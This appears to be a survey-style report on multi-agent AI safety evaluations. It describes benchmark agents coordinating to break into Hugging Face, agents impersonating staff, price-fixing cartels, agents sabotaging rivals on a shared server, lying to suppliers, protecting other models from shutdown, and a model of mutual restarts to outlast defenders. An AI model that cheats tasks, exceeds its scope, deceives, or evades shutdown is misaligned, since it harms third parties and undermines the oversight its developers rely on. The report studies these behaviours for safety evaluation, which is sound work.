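In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep each of them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

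### From one request for help to 70,000 messages

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI had turned off Sol's cyber classifiers for the evaluation.

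ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed signs of other agents at work. Late on 8 July, one of them asked for ideas in a message that others could find. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

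These agents were a small minority of those launched, or 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000. Most of the others probably never had the chance to join, because they didn't find the channel. Agents that did find it were very likely to take part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% did.

### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more budget left. The newcomer became an important coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. The agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the newcomer. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

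The group began as a swarm, and parts of it became orchestrated teams without any person appointing a leader, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual arrangements. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, in which participants specialised in separate "lanes".

The agents also developed rules for working together, which let them claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When the agent in charge of one shared file stopped responding, another announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the missing file with its own copy. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead with it, and another complained that somebody had changed shared material despite its request to wait. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures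 to prove who had written a message. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Why they joined the attack

The agents were trying to find out how ExploitGym would score them. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their flags, though the investigators understand that it would not. They hoped to find useful records of other runs on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for the site and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent found a first way into the company's servers. After another agent confirmed this, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help.

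The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

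Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators describe one agent that decided against taking part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity to outsiders, but none did. Agents occasionally restrained one another. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering.

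Some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group by carrying out experiments that could end their runs. The coordinator that had taken over the first agent's notes often made a long-running agent a "recruiter", which found agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer for these experiments. One reluctant agent apparently went ahead after a recruiter reminded it of its earlier promise and argued that the result would help hundreds of others.

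This behaviour was unprompted, but training may have encouraged it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to others. If so, an agent may have treated a stranger's request on the board much like a legitimate assignment.

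It is also unclear how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The high participation rate could therefore mean that reading the board led agents to misbehave, or that the agents who found it were already inclined to.

### What one agent could not have done

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them, and others produced a result only after that agent had shut down. A lone agent could never use such a result, however large its budget, but the remaining agents in a group can still learn from it.

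Independent agents without a communication channel would also lack this advantage, but a single agent that could restart after each failure and keep its notes would have much of it. A fair baseline would therefore allow restarts. Other milestones, such as building and maintaining shared tools, seem to depend more on total effort, so one agent with the whole group's budget might have reached them too, but more slowly.

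The investigators' list of milestones covers the agents' attempts to cheat the benchmark and the infrastructure they built, but not the attack on Hugging Face. It is harder to say how far a single agent would have got in that attack. One agent found both the credentials and the first way in, and another made the next major advance. But the first agent was following up a request from a third, and hundreds of agents working in parallel then spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than a day. The investigators consider the board critical to the incident because it let agents share discoveries and coordinate complex operations. This is good evidence that communication helped, but it doesn't show how much.

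### The limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. They did not investigate the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. They also could not query the main model, so they could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

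The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of this material. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" for this reason, as quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. They warn that Sol may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

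OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The report is still more independent than most accounts of such incidents, which usually come from the developer alone.

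Even a longer visit would not have provided a control group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the transcripts can't show how often agents with impossible tasks attacked outside systems without contact with other agents. An experiment could measure this by running the same tasks in a sealed replica that contains a decoy company. The experimenters would randomly give some agents a shared channel and keep the rest apart, with the same total budget for each group. They could then compare the share of agents that attacked the decoy and how far the attacks got, to see whether contact changed the agents' propensity to attack or their capability.

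### Similar behaviour in other tests

Agents were already leaving messages for one another on 26 June, on a board that predated the July one. OpenAI erased those messages on 6 July when it replaced the system that held them. Agents in the new runs were communicating again within a day, so they evidently didn't need to find an existing board. However, the two episodes are not fully independent, because some of OpenAI's models had encountered such boards in training.

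The behaviour also occurs outside cyber tests. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on an almost abandoned German-language wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents seem to have been doing a timed web search exercise, and they used the wiki to pool answers. The analysts could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so they know less about the agents' motives than the METR and Redwood investigators do. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered.

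#### Separate runs at the AI Security Institute

In August 2026, AISI disclosed a case involving another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anderson reports that instances of the model coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The model also attempted a real attack on the software supply chain by pressing an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. The incident is therefore better evidence of what the model may do in a test like this than of how it behaves for ordinary customers.

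Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in the OpenAI case. It still matters for how evaluators interpret their results, because they usually treat repeated runs as independent attempts. Suppose that an agent solves a challenge unaided 2% of the time. In 100 isolated runs, the evaluator should expect about two successes. Now suppose that the runs take place one after another, that the 30th is the first to succeed, and that its solution ends up in a public repository where half of the 70 later runs find it. The evaluator would then count about

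1 + 35 + 35 × 0.02 ≈ 37

successes, and could conclude that a single agent is far more capable than it is. Nothing suggests that AISI's scores were wrong by anything like this amount. But a baseline of agents that cannot communicate requires evaluators to check that they really didn't.

#### Gemini agents and the impossible mathematics problems

In October 2026, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs tested how agents respond to an impossible task. It asked agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents had instructions never to stop or give up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

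About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' credentials and evaluation records. Epoch AI noticed and gave the agents a way to write to its staff. They sent 487 messages in three hours, and in some they claimed to be Epoch AI employees. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number of agents as 80, which may include agents that didn't probe the site.

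The agents also set up a message board where they exchanged techniques. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, one agent shared a method for getting past the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used it to finish its task. This is a small but clear example of one agent gaining a capability from another. The article also says that Epoch AI has not independently verified which models were involved, so that detail depends on Trajectory Labs.

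The case resembles the OpenAI incident in that the agents had an impossible task and a way to reach one another. It differs in that Trajectory Labs ordered its agents to persist. The company did not tell them to break in, impersonate anyone or cooperate, but an agent that is not allowed to give up has few options left once the honest ones fail. To separate the effect of the order from that of the impossible task, the company would have needed to run the same agents without the order, and others with the order and a solvable task. Press accounts mention no such comparison.

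Trajectory Labs admits that it should have asked Epoch AI for permission and used stronger safeguards. It suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, as GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports.

### Experiments that isolate peer influence

Check Point, a cybersecurity company, tested whether an agent breaks a rule because it has seen others do so, which none of these incidents shows. Laurmaa, who helped run the experiment as a research engineer at the company, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent in a simulated finance team had to write a report that required a file from a prohibited folder. It could obey the rule only by reporting that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board of updates from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the updates in advance.

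The agent broke the rule less often when the teammates argued for opening the folder. It broke the rule in 33% of runs without any arguments, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one asked for a favour in return for earlier help.

The result was very different when teammates first promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder after all. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

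| Teammates who changed their minds | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 98% |

The second group of four seems to have had more influence than the first. The odds rose from 0.79 to 1 with no reversals to 2.8 to 1 with four and 49 to 1 with eight, so the first four reversals multiplied the odds by about 3.6 and the next four by about 17. If both groups had had the same effect on the odds, eight reversals would have produced a rate of about 91%. One possible reason for the difference is that eight out of ten is a majority and four is not. Laurmaa compares the experiment with Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. But he gives no margins of error, and when a rate is close to 100%, a small error in it changes the odds a lot.

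The agent may also have inferred that opening the folder was now allowed, rather than conforming to its teammates. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, it never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% it gave no explanation. When it did give one, it cited an unverified message claiming that the restriction had been lifted. Seeing eight colleagues suddenly open the folder would make that message look more credible. Repeating the experiment without the message would show how much of the effect remains.

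The agent's silence about its teammates is relevant to the Hugging Face attack. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample mentioned helping their peers, but if agents often fail to report what influenced them, this count may be a poor measure of how much their peers' actions mattered.

The experiment tests how one agent reacts to the appearance of a group. It is not a multi-agent evaluation, because the teammates were scripts and not models. Scripting made influence easier to measure, since the researchers could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change only one thing. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

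Scripted agents can't show how a group of live agents would develop. If ten live agents each broke the rule 44% of the time, about four would open the folder at first, and the experiment suggests that four reversals could then persuade most of the others. But the researchers had tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. If the starting rate were 1%, there would be a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of the ten broke it at first, and the group would then have no bad example to follow. The 98% figure therefore doesn't indicate how often this would happen in practice. Check Point tested one model, which it doesn't name, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting a product that controls what agents can do.

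#### A secret in exchange for help

AE Studio studied open pressure from a group in an internal hackathon. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes nine coding agents that had to repair a faulty pricing service while protecting a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but demanded the token and asked newcomers to run an installation script. Across 181 trials, the coding agents posted the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

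Pressure worked in AE Studio's tests, whereas arguments backfired in Check Point's experiment. The forum had something to offer in return, and the models also differed. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* lists the nine models. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. The 15% average depends on which models AE Studio chose and how often it ran each, so it doesn't describe any single model.

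The comparison doesn't establish that the number of agents mattered. Neither article states whether the ordinary forum also demanded the token. If it didn't, the demand alone could account for the difference. A better control would have a single agent make the same demand and offer the same solution. The articles also don't specify whether the 24 agents were live models or scripts, so it is unclear whether this counts as a multi-agent evaluation.

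Only eight of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their users without being asked, although all 43 admitted it when questioned. The count of 43 is hard to reconcile with the published rate of 15% of 181 trials, which is about 27. Either the 43 include runs from other parts of the experiment, or one of the figures is wrong.

In a separate set of 49 runs, AE Studio did not tell the agents about the forum. These runs come closer to the Hugging Face case, because the agents had to seek out the group themselves. 80% opened the forum and 59% signed up. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script, equal to about 10% and 17% of the roughly 29 that signed up. These rates are somewhat lower than in the main trials, but with so few agents the difference could easily be chance.

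## Autonomy: earning money, competing for resources and self-replication

To keep itself running without anyone in control of it, a model would have to get money or computing power, hold on to it when others wanted it, and probably copy itself to new machines. Researchers have made agents compete for customers and for control of a server, but most tests of self-replication involve only one agent.

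### One agent with a vending machine

The 2025 survey's only autonomy entry, *Vending-Bench* (2025), tests whether an agent can run a small business. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. They chose a business because many hypothetical scenarios of AI harm require a model to acquire capital. Each step is easy, so the benchmark mainly measures whether an agent can keep doing the steps correctly over months of simulated time.

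The agent looks up popular products with a search engine, finds wholesalers and emails them. The next morning, GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about the real companies. To place an order, the agent sends the quantities, a delivery address and an account number, and the goods reach its storage a few days later. It then has to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

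A program calculates sales once a day. GPT-4o has given each product a reference price, a base level of sales, and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. The program adjusts the result for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, then adds random noise. The agent pays a daily fee of $2 for the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score is its cash, plus the cash still in the machine, plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

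Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. A person who did the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. The agents usually went wrong by assuming that an order had arrived as soon as its delivery date came. They tried to stock the machine that morning, got an error, and turned to irrelevant actions instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

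This test counts as multi-agent by the criterion in *PACE*, because the main agent reads reports from a sub-agent. The main agent can't stock the machine, collect cash or set prices itself, so it gives written instructions to the sub-agent, which stands in for a person or robot on the spot. However, the sub-agent has no aims of its own, and Backlund and Petersson didn't test whether replacing it with ordinary commands would make a difference. In the typical failure, the sub-agent correctly reported that the goods were missing, and the main agent drew the wrong conclusion.

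Sonnet questioned its sub-agent more closely than the other leading models did. Skill at delegation may therefore have contributed to its success, but the experiment can't show whether it did. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* calls a later version of the benchmark the company's "first multi-agent eval", which implies that the company doesn't count the original as multi-agent. Under a strict definition of the term, the survey's autonomy column would be empty.

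#### Can an agent cover its own costs?

Vending-Bench 2 is harder. It lasts a simulated year, suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Models are scored on their final bank balance, and GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the cost of running the models, which matters for this threat because a model without an owner would have to pay for its own computing. A simulated year costs $810 in fees for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol started with $500 and finished with $14,428, a gain of about 134 times what it cost to run.

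That ratio is weak evidence about real businesses, because a formula simulates the customers. An escaped model would also have to rent or steal hardware, and might pay much more per token than a developer charges. Still, an agent that couldn't cover its costs even in a simulation would be unlikely to pose this threat, and today's best models cover theirs easily.

Most newer business benchmarks still cover a single business. *AutoVend* (2026) lists four that each cover one online store, cross-border shop or supermarket, and a fifth that covers up to four online stores sharing a warehouse.

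### Rival vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. This is a multi-agent evaluation in which agents can do things a lone agent cannot, such as undercut a rival or agree with one to keep prices high.

*Andon Labs*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. This may make agents collude more readily than they would in an ordinary deployment. Running some games without the threat would show how much difference it makes.

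#### Fable 5 and the limits of 24 runs

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Testing one model at a time could easily miss the difference between a model that starts cartels and one that only joins them. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals despite colluding.

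Five games are few, so the company turned to other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs there, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That looks like a large difference, but it is only suggestive. In total, 13 of the 24 runs had a cartel. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that at least 9 of those 13 would fall among Fable 5's 12 runs is

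[C(12,9)·C(12,4) + C(12,10)·C(12,3) + C(12,11)·C(12,2) + C(12,12)·C(12,1)] / C(24,13) ≈ 0.050,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An equally large gap in favour of Fable 5 would have been just as surprising, so Fisher's exact test doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. Two equally collusive models would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. If the true rates really are 75% and 33%, roughly 26 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of a result below the usual 5% threshold.

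Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high. Together, these figures imply that it sent at least twelve times as many coordination emails. Andon Labs thinks the extra contact partly explains the cartels, which also depended on other agents agreeing to join.

Fable 5's propensity for misconduct is harder to judge because its reasoning referred to the simulation. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical "even in a simulation", but later considered it under the name of market stabilisation. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that knows its victims are imaginary might behave better with real ones. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, so awareness of the simulation didn't remove all restraint.

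#### Opus 5 and the broken truces

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 played six games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human names hid which model ran each vending machine. They could send complaints to a management address. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint received the same automatic reply and led to no action.

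TechFeed describes how one price agreement collapsed. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale, then undercut the others by charging $2.14. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked management to punish Opus 5 for doing so.

Opus 5 suggested that each operator sell different products, another way to avoid competing. It turned down a further price floor on the grounds that it might break American antitrust law. Later it offered its rivals a truce while planning, in its reasoning, to keep undercutting them on the highest-margin items. It proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

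Opus 5's behaviour as a wholesaler may be the most relevant to autonomy. Without being asked to sell to its rivals, it offered them discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had made a similar plan to turn a competitor into a dependent customer. Controlling what others need to operate is closer to the worry about models acquiring power than agreeing on the price of water is.

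Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Both findings can be right, because a model may behave well in a standard audit and badly when it has a profit target, rivals and an overseer that never intervenes. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers regarded Vending-Bench as a source of individual observations, not a sufficient basis for ranking models by reliability.

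#### Opus 5.5, which refused

Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, never colluded in its four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. It considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Six cartels in six games with Opus 5 and none in four with Opus 5.5 is much stronger evidence of a difference than Fable 5's 9 against 4. If the model made no difference and six of the ten games were bound to have a cartel, the chance that all six would be Opus 5's games is 1/C(10,6) = 1/210, or about 0.5%.

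However, the opponents also changed. Opus 5 played against a GPT model that proposed price floors, whereas none of the three models in the later games colluded. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals suggest that the improvement comes partly from the model itself, but a clean test would pit Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 against the same rivals.

Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the claim up, which excludes simple errors. These lies also occur when the model plays alone, so they aren't a product of competition between agents.

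#### What competition does to earnings

The solo runs allow a rough comparison between running a business alone and among rivals. The table gives average final balances. TechFeed's figures for the July games are approximate.

| Model | Alone | In Arena | Arena rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
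| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |

Every model earned less with rivals, as expected when several machines share a street. The ranking also changed. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol when each played alone but lost to it in the Arena, and Grok 4.7 lost its lead over Opus 5.5. Chance could explain both reversals, because the gaps in the Arena are small and each round had only four or six games. At the least, the solo score is an unreliable guide to how much money a model will make against competitors.

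Cheating wasn't necessary to win. Across the six July games, GPT-5.6 Sol made more money than Opus 5, even though Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid only $8.54.

### Collusion without a private channel

Anthropic used a simpler market to study collusion. In a Bertrand game, sellers of identical goods set their prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose D customers each buy one item, each item costs the seller c, and n sellers all charge p. Each seller then earns D(p − c)/n. A seller that cuts its price by a penny takes nearly all the customers and earns almost D(p − c), or nearly n times as much, until the others respond. In a single round, this incentive drives the price down to roughly c.

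Repeated rounds change the incentives. If one betrayal ends the agreement for good, a seller that thinks ahead should stick to the high price as long as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where δ is the value it places on a dollar of profit next round compared with a dollar now. With three sellers, δ has to be at least 0.67. With eight, it has to be at least 0.875, so larger cartels should be harder to keep together.

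Anthropic ran versions with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed them.

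If agents could keep prices high without exchanging messages, that would be a serious finding, because blocking or monitoring messages would not prevent it. Anthropic doesn't publish how far above 10 the price stayed in the version without messages. That figure would help distinguish this behavior from competition, which should also push every seller to the same price, just above cost.

The agents may also have chosen the same price because copies of one model often make identical choices, as Anthropic's agents did when they named their branches of a shared software project. A control group that couldn't see the public board would show whether the agents were responding to rivals' prices or just choosing alike. Testing a mixture of models from different developers would also help.

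The same uniformity can ruin a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. This happened without any need for hostility, because each agent did something that would have worked if no other agent had done it.

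### Organisations and an open-ended village

The pricing game has no single-agent baseline because a lone seller can't form a cartel. In 2026, Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents on tasks that both could do, including business consulting and software development. In each task, the business goal conflicted with ethical considerations. The organisations achieved more for the business than single agents did, but behaved less ethically.

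This comparison is especially useful to developers because it suggests that a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. One possible reason is that an agent responsible for a small part of the work sees less of the harm, much as the sub-agents in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign saw only harmless-looking tasks. Another is that organisations pursue their goal more effectively than single agents do, and ethical limits were in the way of that goal. Testing a single agent with the organisation's whole budget would help to distinguish between these explanations.

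The AI Village, a public project by the organisation Sage, tests groups of agents under much less controlled conditions. Models from several companies have their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and work towards open-ended goals. In their first project, in 2025, they raised roughly $2,000 for charity. Unlike the earnings in vending machine simulations, this was real money. But people could watch the agents and talk to them, so some donors may have given because of the novelty. The project also didn't test a single agent with the same goal and audience, so it is unknown whether working as a group helped. As evidence for the autonomy threat, the project is more useful for identifying practical obstacles to earning money than for measuring a capability.

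### Three agents on one server

Agents in the Arena could take a rival's customers but not its machine. In another Anthropic experiment, agents could lock one another out completely.

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a virtual machine each and told them to rewrite a Python program on a separate server they shared. Each agent had to rewrite it in a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript, so they could not all succeed. At first, the agents didn't know about each other. Anthropic based the scenario on something it had seen in real use and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

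Every model tested quickly concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing its work and began to sabotage the other agents. Agents disabled rival accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would not stop it. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, so this is evidence of a propensity for sabotage, although the agents' instructions could not all be followed, which strongly encouraged it.

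Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached some resolution within two hours.

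With 120 episodes, the 98% is unlikely to be a fluke, but it makes Mythos 5 look better than it should because it reflects only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then later restored their access and made peace. On a real server, the lockout might already have done damage by then. Anthropic could also report the share of episodes in which any agent used force at any point, which would measure the danger better.

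A truce isn't always good for the users who instructed the agents. Agents often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide, which is probably the best available outcome. But in several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled a question that belonged to their users by organising a contest to see which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions.

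This is one of the most direct tests of whether agents will fight over a resource, but Anthropic used the same scenario in every episode. Each episode also involved three copies of one model, which may understand and trust one another more easily than agents from different developers would. A useful control would keep a single agent on the server and have a simple script undo its work at intervals. If the agent escalated just as quickly against the script, the hostility would have little to do with the presence of other agents.

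### Self-replication

The agents on the shared server wrote what Anthropic calls self-replicating malware. This is much easier than the self-replication described in safety frameworks. A malicious script can be a few lines long, and copying it requires only access to another computer. A language model that copies itself has to move its weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and find expensive hardware to run them on.

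AISI's RepliBench splits self-replication into separate tests of whether an agent can obtain resources, copy weights out of a protected system, start the copy on new hardware and keep it running. In the original tests in spring 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when given ten attempts at each task. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

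AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put the success rate on such tests at about 60% in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. Models have improved considerably since then, but success rates on the separate parts overstate the chance of completing the whole process. If the process had four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four would be about 13% (0.6^4).

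RepliBench tests one agent at a time. In the closest experiment with a second model, Potter and colleagues tested in 2026 whether models would protect another model from being shut down, without instructions to do so. Some did, for instance by tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model's weights to a different server. The experiment measures what one model will do on another's behalf, but not what two active agents could achieve together.

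No published test appears to have several live agents help one another replicate, or to measure whether a group is harder to shut down than a single agent. The weight-transfer test outlined in the 2025 survey would come close, but no one seems to have built it.

#### Why a group might be harder to switch off

A simple model shows what such a test could find. Suppose that the defenders have a 10% chance of shutting down any given agent each day. A lone agent survives for 30 days with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. Two agents that ignore each other improve the odds only a little. The probability that at least one is still running after 30 days is

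1 − (1 − 0.9^30)^2 ≈ 0.08.

Now suppose that each agent checks on the other and restarts it by the next day if it has stopped. The pair disappears only if the defenders catch both on the same day. If the defenders find each agent independently, the chance of this is 1% per day, and the pair lasts 30 days with probability 0.99^30, or about 74%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the agents restarting each other rather than from simply having a second copy.

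This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the agents are independent. If both agents depend on one cloud account, suspending it stops them both, and the pair lasts no longer than a lone agent. A test would therefore need defenders who can use one copy to find another, and some agents that have to find their own separate hosts.

The test should also include a group whose members can't communicate, and a lone agent with a script that restarts it. Administrators have used such scripts for decades, and the agents on Anthropic's shared server wrote their own. If the script worked as well as a second agent, the danger would come from any access to a second machine. If the second agent did better, evaluators who tested only single agents would be underestimating how long a model could stay out of control. A second agent might do better because it could earn money for a new server or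 work out how the defenders had found its partner.

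## AI research and engineering by groups of agents

Groups of agents pose two threats in AI research. They could speed up AI development until people can no longer oversee it, but only if they do the research well. They could also corrupt research that people entrust to them, for instance by reporting that a safety method works when it doesn't. Testing for one threat provides little evidence about the other, because a team too slow to speed up AI development can still mislead the people who rely on it.

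Anthropic assesses acceleration under the heading of automated research and development. Corrupted research fits under a broader heading, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which concerns models that have access to sensitive assets and some ability to hide what they do.

### How Anthropic judges automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The substitution condition is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The acceleration condition is that AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

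In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 met neither condition. The most important evidence was that its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and didn't find it close to replacing them, especially senior staff. To assess acceleration, the company used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a negligible difference given that both 95% confidence intervals are more than 8 points wide. Anthropic also tracks productivity, usage and output internally, but publishes little of this data for competitive reasons.

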